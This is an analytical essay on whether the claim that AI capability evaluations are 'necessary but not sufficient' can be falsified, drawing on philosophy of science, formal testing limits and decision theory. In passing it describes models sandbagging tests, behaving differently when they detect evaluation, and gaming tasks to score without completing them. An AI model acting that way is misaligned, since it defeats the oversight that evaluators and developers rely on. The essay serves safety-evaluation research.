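# Can the claim that AI capability evaluations are necessary but not sufficient be shown false?

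## What the claim says and who makes it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The tests that matter most for safety measure abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Developers run such tests on their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and specialist organisations run others. Several leading AI companies base their safety policies on the results.

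People who defend AI capability evaluations often call them necessary but not sufficient for managing the risks of AI. This claim is hard to argue with, partly because an evaluation that fails looks like support for "not sufficient", so it is fair to ask whether the claim is falsifiable. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. For example, "this drug lowers blood pressure" is falsifiable because a trial could find no drop, but "this drug helps the patients it suits" fits any result.

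### From a test to a release decision

Evaluators of hacking ability often use an exercise called capture the flag. They set up a computer system with a weakness in it, hide a "flag" inside (usually a short string of text) and have an AI agent try to retrieve it. The agent consists of a language model and software that lets it run commands, read the output and try again. Returning the right string shows that the agent got in, so a program can score the attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, uses the format extensively. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, gives the reasons: the tasks can cover many different skills, they range from easy to long multi-step break-ins, and the scoring is automatic.

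Google DeepMind runs capture-the-flag tests too. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on the company's methods, Phuong (2024) described three suites of these tests. Phuong acknowledged that the puzzles were toy examples, designed mainly for entertainment and training, and that none were yet hard enough to show that a model had reached the danger level.

A model's score depends partly on how hard the evaluators try to elicit its abilities. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, by writing better prompts, giving it tools, training it further on similar tasks or getting around its refusals. When Phuong's colleagues began doing this seriously, they raised their scores by about another 30% within a few weeks.

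To turn a score into a decision, a developer needs a capability threshold. This is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which the developer says it will add safeguards or hold the model back. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as filtering its output, limiting who may use it, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). A safety framework is the published policy that ties thresholds to safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

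METR is a research organisation that tests how much AI agents can do on their own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when it was called ARC Evals, explains the logic with an example from biology. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps for a weapon, the developer would have to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, and that nobody could steal the weights. If it could not block the help, it would withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. If it could not protect the weights, it would secure them as well as it could and develop no further models with such abilities until its security improved.

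When the dangerous ability does not appear, the evaluators have a null result, and the developer can go ahead with its existing safeguards. Companies rely on such results. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes a report that calls certain hacking challenges "effective rule-out evaluations" because a model without the skills to solve them is unlikely to be much help to an expert attacker. A wrong null result can do real damage. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank analysis, describes how a model that strategically underperformed in a test could be released broadly without the safeguards, monitoring and access limits that its actual abilities require.

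### Who says "necessary" and who says "not sufficient"

The claim in its familiar form dates from 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) called model evaluation "a necessary but *not sufficient* strategy for identifying and mitigating extreme risks". Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concludes that evaluation is "not a panacea", since it will not catch every extreme risk, but is still "a necessary component of the governance infrastructure".

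Shevlane and colleagues used "model evaluation" to cover both capability tests and tests of whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. They argued briefly that evaluation is necessary because developers and regulators must be able to identify dangerous capabilities to limit the risks, and because the findings would inform decisions about training, release, security and what to tell outsiders. But even if developers and regulators need to know what a model can do, it doesn't follow that they must find out by testing it. In the same paper, Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that other tools for assessing risk exist, such as theoretical study of the incentives that act on a model during training. They called evaluation "one of the main tools" without arguing that the others would be inadequate.

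In 2024, UK AISI said that evaluations are not sufficient, but it did not go as far as calling them necessary. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that "Evaluations alone are not sufficient to deliver on AISI's mission". The institute added that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". Eight months later, it judged the science too young for anyone to certify a model, but called independent evaluations "a critical part of incentivising best efforts at improving safety", where "critical" is a looser word than "necessary".

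A footnote in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) calls pre-deployment testing "likely a necessary measure" for responsible development, "albeit one that is insufficient to ensure safety on its own". The post is mostly about the insufficiency. Its subtitle on METR's site describes such testing as "not an adequate framework for AI risk management". Before a model is released to the public, thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it and the model can misbehave. METR's recommendations included earlier testing, better security and more disclosure. Its practice has since moved in the same direction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

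*Our Current Policy Positions* (2024), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related dangers, opened with "Evaluations alone are insufficient" and called for several layers of defence. In *A starter guide for Evals*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, compared evaluations to testing in a pandemic, which improves people's decisions but is not enough by itself. In September 2026 Apollo made a narrower claim about necessity, that embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders with the same access as employees, are "necessary for meaningful external testing". It wrote that tests of the finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that Hobbhahn had already said in July that public release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". An organisation can hold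 this view and still think testing indispensable, but the testing it has in mind is no longer the pre-launch check that most safety frameworks were built around.

Developers have tended to express the claim through procedures. Phuong described Google DeepMind's procedure, in which tests should raise the alarm some time before an ability becomes exploitable, and the company has committed to new safeguards at that point. A promise to test is weaker than a claim that tests are necessary, and Phuong conceded that the link between the tests and the threats was still "very rough". Popular writing is less careful. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* (2026) calls evaluations "imperfect but necessary tools" without saying what they are necessary for.

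### What each half asserts

Calling the tests necessary implies that nobody can manage the risks adequately without them. Read strictly, this covers every alternative, including ones few people have tried, such as treating each new model as dangerous until someone shows otherwise. Many defenders may mean only that managing the risks would be much harder without the tests. Defenders also differ on what the tests are necessary for. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind finding and reducing extreme risks, which is a matter of results. METR wrote of developing AI "responsibly", and many people would say that responsible development includes testing by definition.

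"Not sufficient" asserts much less, only that severe harm can still follow when a developer runs the tests well. One route to harm is enough to make that true, and Shevlane and colleagues listed several. Users might combine a model with tools released after the test. Evaluators might not have thought of the relevant path to disaster, or people might trust a good score so much that they release a risky model. A company could also get a bad result and carry on anyway.

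### Why a null result proves little

The most technical reason for "not sufficient" is that a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot easily show that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations give a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. If an agent solves a capture-the-flag challenge, evaluators know that the model can do at least that much. If the agent fails, they know only that it failed with those prompts and tools, because no principled method exists for telling whether they got the best out of the model. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) had already made the same point.

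Barnett and Thiergart's main example is the performance of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on a set of hacking problems called CyberSecEval 2. The problems included buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. In the original test, the model exploited 5% of these. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

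That huge gap shows how badly a test with weak elicitation can mislead, but not that a test with strong elicitation would mislead as much. Barnett and Thiergart note that, to judge the risk of human misuse, evaluators need only be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, though they lose that advantage if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can outdo attackers in principle, but doubt that current tests manage it. They are more pessimistic about a model that pursues its own goals, since it might use abilities that no evaluator found or do badly in a test on purpose. In May, Apollo Research (2026) raised the related worry that a deceptive model that can tell a test from real use could appear benign in the test and behave differently in real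 use.

For a while evaluators got around the problem by keeping some tasks too hard for any model to do. Even then the upper bound on a model's abilities was uncertain. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview, it found the model no more capable than the best public one it had evaluated, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound" its abilities. By early 2026, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), the best models could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen tasks in METR's suite. METR expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the estimate was 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. When METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, its estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, because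 the model kept finding ways to score well without completing the tasks. *The perilous state of frontier AI* recounts that METR dismissed the range as meaningless.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic judged whether Opus 4.6 could automate research after the model had outgrown most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The case is usually cited to show the limits of testing, but it also bears on whether evaluations are necessary, because a developer reached a judgement about a dangerous ability largely by other means. It does not settle whether that judgement deserved much trust.

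### What critics could bring against the claim

A critic could start with missed capabilities, meaning abilities that tests reported as absent or below a threshold but that the same model later turned out to have. A few such cases would be unsurprising, but a long run of them involving the most important abilities would suggest that the tests do not provide the knowledge that supposedly makes them necessary.

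Thresholds that never bind would be a different kind of evidence. A threshold binds when crossing it, or possibly crossing it, leads a developer to do something burdensome that it would not otherwise have done. Even if the tests were perfectly accurate, the thresholds could never bind if companies set them too high or rewrote them as models approached them.

The broadest criticism is that evaluation results never change decisions, so companies would have released the same models with the same safeguards whatever the tests had found. Apollo Research conceded in 2023 that if auditors' recommendations lead to no safety improvements, "there is not much point in doing audits". *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* uses this concession to argue against the whole field. It argues that evaluations make sense only alongside laws that require action on the results, that those laws do not exist, and that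 work on evaluations takes effort away from passing them.

A test that occasionally improves a decision can still be a poor use of scarce people and time. Shevlane and colleagues warned that evaluations can also create risks, for example that another developer could train a model on a published set of dangerous test questions. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations "clearly do not justify the prominence they have and the resources they command". Apollo listed affordable audits among the assumptions behind its plans. If audits turned out to be slow and expensive, it expected most leading developers to avoid serious auditing unless regulation forced them to.

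## Why failures of testing do not refute the claim as usually stated

Suppose a company tests whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. Whether or not the test finds this ability, and whether or not things go well afterwards, a defender can naturally reconcile the outcome with the claim.

### Four outcomes

If a test finds no dangerous capability and no harm follows, a defender of the claim can say that the test cleared the model correctly. If the test finds none but someone later does harm with the model, the defender can say that "not sufficient" already means tests can miss things. If the test does find a dangerous capability, the company adds safeguards and no harm follows, the episode looks like proof that the test was needed. And if the company ignores the result and harm follows, the defender can say that the test worked, but that tests are not sufficient unless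 someone acts on them.

People might also ignore a warning from an evaluation and see no harm follow, but a defender of the claim can explain this too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. The warning may therefore have come before the model was dangerous, as a good warning should.

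The philosopher Karl Popper distrusted theories that fit every outcome. Popper (1957), in *Science*, imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Alfred Adler's psychology explained both by feelings of inferiority. The first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that the theory could not explain. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted that starlight would bend as it passed the Sun, and the astronomers who checked this during an eclipse in 1919 could have found that it did not.

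The comparison with Adler is only partly fair to the defender. Adler's theory was meant to explain what both men did, but "tests are necessary", taken literally, does not apply to any of the outcomes above, because the company ran a test in all of them. To refute it, someone has to find a risk that stayed low although nobody ran the tests, and a missed capability is not such a case.

By the same logic, defenders of the claim cannot count successes as evidence for it. Popper held that a confirmation counts only if the result could have gone against the theory. When a company adds safeguards after an alarm and no harm follows, this does not support the claim that evaluations are necessary, because no outcome would have counted against it. A model that was harmless all along would have produced the same result.

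"Not sufficient" has a different logical form, because it asserts only that some route to harm exists. One clear case permanently establishes a claim that something exists, but refuting such a claim is very hard, because a failed search in one place leaves everywhere else to search. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns. Anyone who wants to show the whole claim false therefore has to challenge "necessary", though being hard to refute is not a fault in "not sufficient".

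### Three meanings of "necessary"

Some people treat the claim as true by definition. In their view, releasing a model without testing it is irresponsible whatever happens next, so no observation can count against the claim. If a company released ten untested models and none did any harm, a defender could say that the company had been reckless ten times and been lucky, like a drunk driver who gets home safely. People can still dispute the definition, but with thought experiments rather than incidents. For example, anyone who thinks a company could responsibly skip the tests if it gave every model the strictest safeguards available should reject the definition.

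Others make a causal claim, that nobody can keep the risk low without tests. A developer who did so would refute this, and a whole industry that did so would be more convincing still. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because severe harms are rare anyway. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, a statistical rule of thumb puts its chance per trial below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So if companies released 100 untested models and no disaster followed, the chance of disaster could still be as high as 3% per release, which is not low.

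A critic can also attack the causal reading by argument alone. Without testing a model, a company could still take any step that an alarming result would have prompted. It could give each new model the safeguards meant for the most dangerous ones, or keep it off the market, and the risk from release would be no higher than if a test had prompted the same step. The company would need some idea of which dangers to guard against and some assurance that the safeguards worked, but neither requires it to measure each model's abilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a related proposal by the policy researchers Miotti and Wasil, under which developers would have to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", a common practice in other high-risk sectors.

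Strict safeguards for every model would be expensive, because many models would have protections they did not need. But a defender who objects to the expense has changed the claim from "tests are necessary" to "tests make it cheaper for companies to keep the risk low."

On the comparative reading, the claim means that tests improve decisions enough to justify their cost, compared with the best other use of the same people and money. It would count against this if results never changed a decision, or if an alternative reduced risk as much for less. Researchers can look for both and roughly estimate the benefit. This reading is the easiest to test and probably the most useful, but "necessary" is an odd word for it, because tests that are narrowly the best use of resources this year could be a worse use than an alternative next year.

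### "Better elicitation was needed"

When an evaluation turns out to have missed a capability, a natural response is that the evaluators should have tried harder to draw it out. In the early twentieth century, the physicist and philosopher Duhem explained in *Physical Theory and Experiment* why this kind of response is so often available. Newton thought of light as a stream of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speeds and found that light is slower in water. Duhem pointed out that this proved something was wrong with Newton's system but did not prove that light isn't made of projectiles, because the prediction also depended on assumptions about the forces that act on them. A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one.

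A null result also depends on assumptions. To conclude from "the model failed our hacking tasks" that "the model would be little help to an attacker", evaluators have to assume that the tasks resemble real attacks, that they have thought of the right attacks, that they drew out the model's full ability, and that the model was not underperforming on purpose. Companies that treat a null result as permission to go on building stronger models must also assume, as Barnett and Thiergart discuss, that milder "precursor" abilities will appear before the dangerous ones, and early enough for evaluators to notice them. When a company turns out to be wrong about a model, the incident alone may not reveal which assumption failed. If everyone blames a failure to draw out the model's full ability, they can keep the other assumptions and still argue for testing.

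Weak elicitation is sometimes the cause of a low score, and evaluators can sometimes check whether it is. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a problem from the symptoms of the whole body, and not to a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and examine it. Evaluators can occasionally test one part separately, as the watchmaker does. When Naptime researchers changed only the software around GPT-4 Turbo, its hacking score jumped, so weak elicitation does explain much of the low first score. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's view does not imply that people can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else.

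It helps if evaluators write down their assumptions before the result comes in, because a developer that leaves its assumptions vague can decide after a failure which of them to give up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on this. In its framework, the developer acknowledged that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, need many assumptions, but did not spell them out.

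One such excuse may be reasonable, but a long series of them should make people suspicious. The philosopher Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, offered a way to judge the series. He observed that scientists protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it, and he did not blame them for it. He called research progressive if it led to surprising predictions that came true, and degenerating if it only caught up with facts that everyone already knew. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers saved Newton's laws by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be and found Neptune in 1846. Lakatos thought that Marxists, by contrast, had explained away their failed predictions only after the event.

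By this standard, "better elicitation was needed" is a poor answer if evaluators give it after every surprise and learn nothing further from it. It would be a good answer if they then correctly predicted, for example, how much ten times the elicitation effort would raise a model's score. That would give them some basis for judging how much ability a test had missed.

Some defenders, including METR and Apollo Research, have already made a larger adjustment by turning from pre-release tests towards earlier assessment inside the companies. METR warned about dangers that arise before release, and did so before the incidents that Apollo cited, which counts in METR's favour. But the warning concerned the limits of the old tests. To support the new kind of assessment, evaluators would have to make a prediction about it, such as which problems people inside a company will find and outside testers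 will miss.

Lakatos also gives the claim's defender some support. He thought that young research programmes deserve leniency, sometimes for decades, and that there is "no refutation without a better theory". A critic of the comparative reading has to name an alternative anyway, which meets the second demand. The leniency is harder to accept here because companies already use null results to justify releasing models, whereas physicists could give a promising theory time.

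### The defender's reply

A defender of the claim may reply that "Test before you release" is a policy recommendation, which need not be a scientific hypothesis. Popper might have agreed, since, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that unfalsifiable claims could be meaningful and often useful. The defender can add that a necessary condition is still necessary when something else is missing. For example, fire needs oxygen even though a damp match may fail to light when oxygen is present.

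The first part of this reply is correct about recommendations, but a recommendation to run tests is good only if the tests help, which is a question of fact. Companies cannot settle that question by pointing to the tests they already run. Duhem distinguished experiments that test a theory from experiments that apply it. Someone who measures a battery's voltage to light a bulb is not checking the laws of electricity. Similarly, a company that tests a model to choose its safeguards is relying on the test without checking whether it works.

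Researchers could find out how often a test detects an ability by running the test on a model they already know has that ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls such a model a positive control. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

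The point about the match is also correct, but it defends the claim less well than it seems to. If tests usually failed to identify dangerous abilities, the claim might still be true, but we would lose the reason Shevlane and colleagues gave for believing it.

In the extreme case, failures of testing do refute a version of the claim, as Kaur's arithmetic shows. Suppose that a red team, meaning people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team attacks a model and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. But if the team would succeed 90% of the time against both kinds, neither success nor failure changes those odds, so the result cannot be necessary for keeping risk low. The defender can still say that some better test is necessary, which may be true but is not a reason to run this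 one.

### When "not sufficient" is a theorem

Recent formal work partly proves the other half of the claim. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study what evaluators who cannot inspect a model's internals can learn from a limited number of questions about its answers to all the others.

Evaluators can learn a lot from random samples if they only want to estimate a model's average performance in each of several known settings. The number of samples they need grows in proportion to the number of settings if the settings have nothing in common. If the settings overlap enough, it grows only with the logarithm of that number, because each sample carries information about several settings.

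A claim that the model never fails is much harder to establish. Suppose the model answers yes or no to every string of $n$ bits, giving $2^n$ possible inputs, and "yes" is a failure. Wu and colleagues compare a model that never fails with one that fails only on a short run of neighbouring inputs at a random place. Unless the evaluator tries one of those inputs, the two models give identical answers, and any conclusion the evaluator draws will be wrong about one of them. If only one input is bad, an evaluator who tries a quarter of all inputs will still miss it three times in four. For inputs of 40 bits, about the length of five typed characters, a quarter is about 275 billion inputs. Knowing that the model is simple does not help, since even a very small circuit can fail in this way.

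The proof assumes that the evaluator cannot look inside the model, can try only a small share of the possible inputs, and knows of no connection between the answers already seen and the rest. It also assumes that the claim under test concerns every input, or the total number of failures, rather than an average.

Without these conditions, the result can fail to hold. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. A wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so a test on twenty random inputs would miss the error about once in a million times.

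Language models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Wu and colleagues expect their result to extend to neural networks but have not proved it. A model that can explain how to make a weapon in answer to one question can probably do so for similar questions, so ordinary abilities have some of the structure that the theorem leaves out. An ability that appeared only after a secret trigger phrase would have almost none of that structure.

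Two papers from November 2026 approach the problem through the theory of computation. One of them, *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, starts from the fact that "this program never does anything unsafe" covers every input and any number of steps. One unsafe run refutes the statement, but no finite list of safe runs proves it, and any mechanical rule for when to stop testing will pass infinitely many unsafe programs as safe. Evaluators avoid this problem where they can list and check every possible path, though they then have to make sure the list matches the system in use.

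*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. A language model with external memory can in principle run any program, and no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Strictly, this argument requires unlimited memory, which real agents lack. It also does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe.

Companies rarely need certainty to release a model, however. They mostly want to know whether a null result makes danger less likely, and Kaur works out when it does. Kaur compares two possibilities, that a model produces harmful output at some rate $p$ and that it does so at half that rate. When $p$ is small, it takes about $-2\ln(\tau)/p$ harmless answers in a row to reduce the odds of the higher rate to a fraction $\tau$ of what they were. If the harm is ten times rarer, the evaluator needs ten times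 as many. The last column below uses 520 prompts because AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has that many.

| Rate of harmful output | Harmless answers needed to cut the odds tenfold | Chance that a model with this rate gives 520 harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

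A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence about harms that would occur 1% of the time but almost none about harms that would occur one time in 10,000. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds that a model is dangerous once the rate of harm falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent and resemble what users will actually ask. Both assumptions are generous; benchmark prompts, for example, often share templates. But skilled attackers who adapt can do far better than a fixed list. If a red team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attack by that team is as strong evidence as a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 harm.

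Kaur also says the limit would be overturned if someone showed that adaptive attacks can find rare harms with effort that grows more slowly than the harms' rarity. This version of "not sufficient" is falsifiable because it specifies a rate, a budget and a kind of test.

None of this mathematics supports the claim that evaluations are necessary. A proof that black-box tests cannot rule out rare failures is a reason to add other safeguards, but it is equally a reason to move spending from the tests to those safeguards.

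## When a test result is worth its cost

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out a general way to value an experiment that someone can pay for before making a choice under uncertainty. The experiment's value depends only on its effect on the choice. A result that makes the person switch to a better option is worth the improvement, while one that leaves the original choice in place is worth nothing, even if it teaches the person a lot.

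Nobody knows the result beforehand, so Raiffa and Schlaifer averaged over the results that might come up. In terms of losses, the value of information is

$$V = \min_a E[L(a)] - E_z\big[\min_a E[L(a) \mid z]\big]$$

Here $L(a)$ is the loss from action $a$, which depends on facts the decision-maker doesn't know, and $z$ is the test result. The first term is the expected loss of the best choice without the result. The second is the expected loss when the decision-maker chooses after seeing the result. The test is worth running only if it costs less than $V$.

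A test's cost can be subtracted from its value only if both are measured in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer gave the example of a clinic director who is considering a new drug and can measure both in patients cured, including the patients in the trial. A common unit is harder to find for AI, where the losses may include deaths and testing may delay products, but anyone who decides whether to release a model already trades these off in some way.

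In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Howard asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant. The company's own cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would raise the expected profit by 1/96, while learning the rivals' lowest bid would raise it by 27/96. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the rivals' bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to decide whether to win the contract. Each gain is also the most that any real investigation of the same quantity could be worth.

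### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. It can release the model with or without extra safeguards, and its losses are as follows.

| | Capability present (10%) | Capability absent (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 1,000 | 0 |
| Release with safeguards | 140 | 40 |

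The safeguards cost 40 in either case. If the capability is present, a further 100 of harm gets past them.

Suppose there is no test. Releasing without safeguards has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Releasing with them has an expected loss of 0.1 × 140 + 0.9 × 40 = 50, so the developer should use the safeguards.

With a perfect test, the developer would use safeguards only if the capability was present. Its expected loss would be 0.1 × 140 + 0.9 × 0 = 14, so perfect information is worth 50 − 14 = 36. The whole gain comes from not putting safeguards on harmless models (0.9 × 40 = 36), because a careful developer would have used safeguards on the dangerous ones even without the test.

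Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models but also 20% of harmless ones. After each result, the developer must decide whether danger is likely enough to justify safeguards. If the chance of danger is $q$, safeguards are better when $140q + 40(1-q)$ is less than $1{,}000q$, which happens when $q$ is above 40/900, or about 4.4%.

The test flags a model with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and a flagged model is dangerous with probability 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. It clears a model with probability 0.74, and a cleared model is dangerous with probability 0.02/0.74, or about 2.7%. The developer should therefore use safeguards only if the test flags the model.

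| Model | Result | Chance | Safeguards? | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Flagged | 0.08 | Yes | 140 | 11.2 |
| Dangerous | Cleared | 0.02 | No | 1,000 | 20.0 |
| Harmless | Flagged | 0.18 | Yes | 40 | 7.2 |
| Harmless | Cleared | 0.72 | No | 0 | 0.0 |

The last column adds up to 38.4, so the test is worth 50 − 38.4 = 11.6.

Now suppose the test catches only 50% of dangerous models and still flags 20% of harmless ones. A flagged model is dangerous with probability 0.05/0.23, or about 22%, and a cleared model with probability 0.05/0.77, or about 6.5%. The result changes the developer's belief, but both probabilities are above 4.4%, so the developer should use safeguards either way and the test is worth nothing.

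The break-even point lies between these two tests. Let $s$ be the share of dangerous models that the test catches. Compared with putting safeguards on everything, following the test saves 40 whenever it clears a harmless model, an average of 0.72 × 40 = 28.8. It loses 860 whenever it clears a dangerous one, an average of 0.1 × (1 − $s$) × 860 = 86(1 − $s$). These are equal when 1 − $s$ = 28.8/86, so $s$ is about 0.665, or two-thirds.

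The 50% test has zero value only if the developer knows to ignore it. A developer that trusts the test and drops the safeguards after every clean result raises its expected loss from 50 to 64.2, so it would do better not to test. Shevlane and colleagues warned about this danger of false reassurance.

A test looks much better if the developer would otherwise have released the model without safeguards, with an expected loss of 100. The 80% test cuts this loss to 38.4, a gain of 61.6, and even the 50% test cuts it to 64.2, a gain of 35.8. This may explain some of the disagreement about testing, because people who expect companies to do nothing without an alarming result can reasonably value a mediocre test. But the developer could gain 50, more than the 50% test provides, by putting safeguards on every model without testing.

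### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, testing first and doing nothing. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the chance of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the chance is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. The test is worthwhile only if the chance is between the two.

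In the AI example, if the 80% test were free, it would be worth running when the chance of a dangerous capability is between about 1.1% and 15.7%. If it cost 5, that range would narrow to between about 1.9% and 13.2%. A developer that already put the chance at 30% should therefore add the safeguards and skip this test. The test is most valuable, at about 23, when the chance is 4.4% and the developer is indifferent between adding the safeguards and not adding them. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) likewise finds that manufacturers can justify more testing when they are less certain how safe a system is.

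These thresholds treat the test as pass or fail, but many evaluations produce a score. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that this simplification leads doctors to test too little, because the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Suppose the chance of danger is 20%, so that the 80% test is worthless. If evaluators flagged models at a lower score, the same test might catch 95% of dangerous models and falsely flag 50% of harmless ones. It would then be worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 40 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 860 = 7.4.

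The cost of safeguards matters at least as much. If they cost 10 instead of 40, and the chance of danger were still 10%, following the 80% test would save only 7.2 on harmless models and lose 17.8 on dangerous ones, so the test would be worth nothing instead of 11.6. Cheaper safeguards therefore weaken the case for testing, and a defender who thinks that tests will always be needed is assuming that safeguards will stay expensive.

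The example also treats the detection rate as fixed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat it as rising with the danger. They put danger on a single scale and estimate a model's level as the highest that any test detects. If the tests have a constant sensitivity $r$, the chance of detecting that a model is a distance $d$ past a threshold is $1 - e^{-rd}$. This chance is zero when the model has only just reached the threshold, because $d$ is then zero.

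Their tests never raise false alarms, which would lower the break-even detection rate in the example from two-thirds to about 58%. Even so, a model would have to go about $0.87/r$ past the threshold before the tests were worth following. This is a reason to set the alarm well below the dangerous level, as Google DeepMind says it tries to do, though a lower alarm will also flag more harmless models.

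### Four ways a test can be worthless

Sometimes even a perfect test could not change the best choice. In the example, this would happen if safeguards had no downside on harmless models, because the developer should then use them on every model. Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove a general version in *Reliability of AI Agents*. They studied a company that evaluates and repairs an AI system for interviewing job applicants, and showed that a finding has zero value exactly when the best repair is the same under every finding. To check for this problem, an observer could ask a developer what it would do if it were certain that a capability was present, and what it would do if it were certain that the capability was absent. If the answers are the same, no test can help with that decision.

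Even if a developer gives different answers to those questions, its test may not distinguish models with the capability from models without it well enough to guide its decision. Evaluators can check this with the test's detection rate, which Kaur's positive controls would supply, and its false-alarm rate, which models without the capability would supply. They can then compare the two rates with a break-even point based on the developer's own estimates of its losses.

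Human graders can add errors. Zhang and Esposito found that two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The system's progress appeared to level off when the stricter reviewer joined, but after correcting for differences between the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the system had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period.

A single missed capability is little evidence about these rates, so a critic needs to show how often a test misses dangerous models. The 80% test misses one in five and is still worth 11.6. In a follow-up to the bidding problem, Howard calculated that the company would be worse off with probability 7/32 if it knew its own cost, although the information was worth having on average.

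An accurate test can also be worthless because nobody has the authority or the will to act on it. A developer that releases every model without safeguards has an expected loss of 100 whatever its tests find. Zhang and Esposito show that if findings cannot affect repairs, an evaluation programme's net value is minus its cost. Bova and colleagues name competition between AI companies as one obstacle to acting on good estimates. Giving the decision to someone else might restore the test's value, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the test should be dropped.

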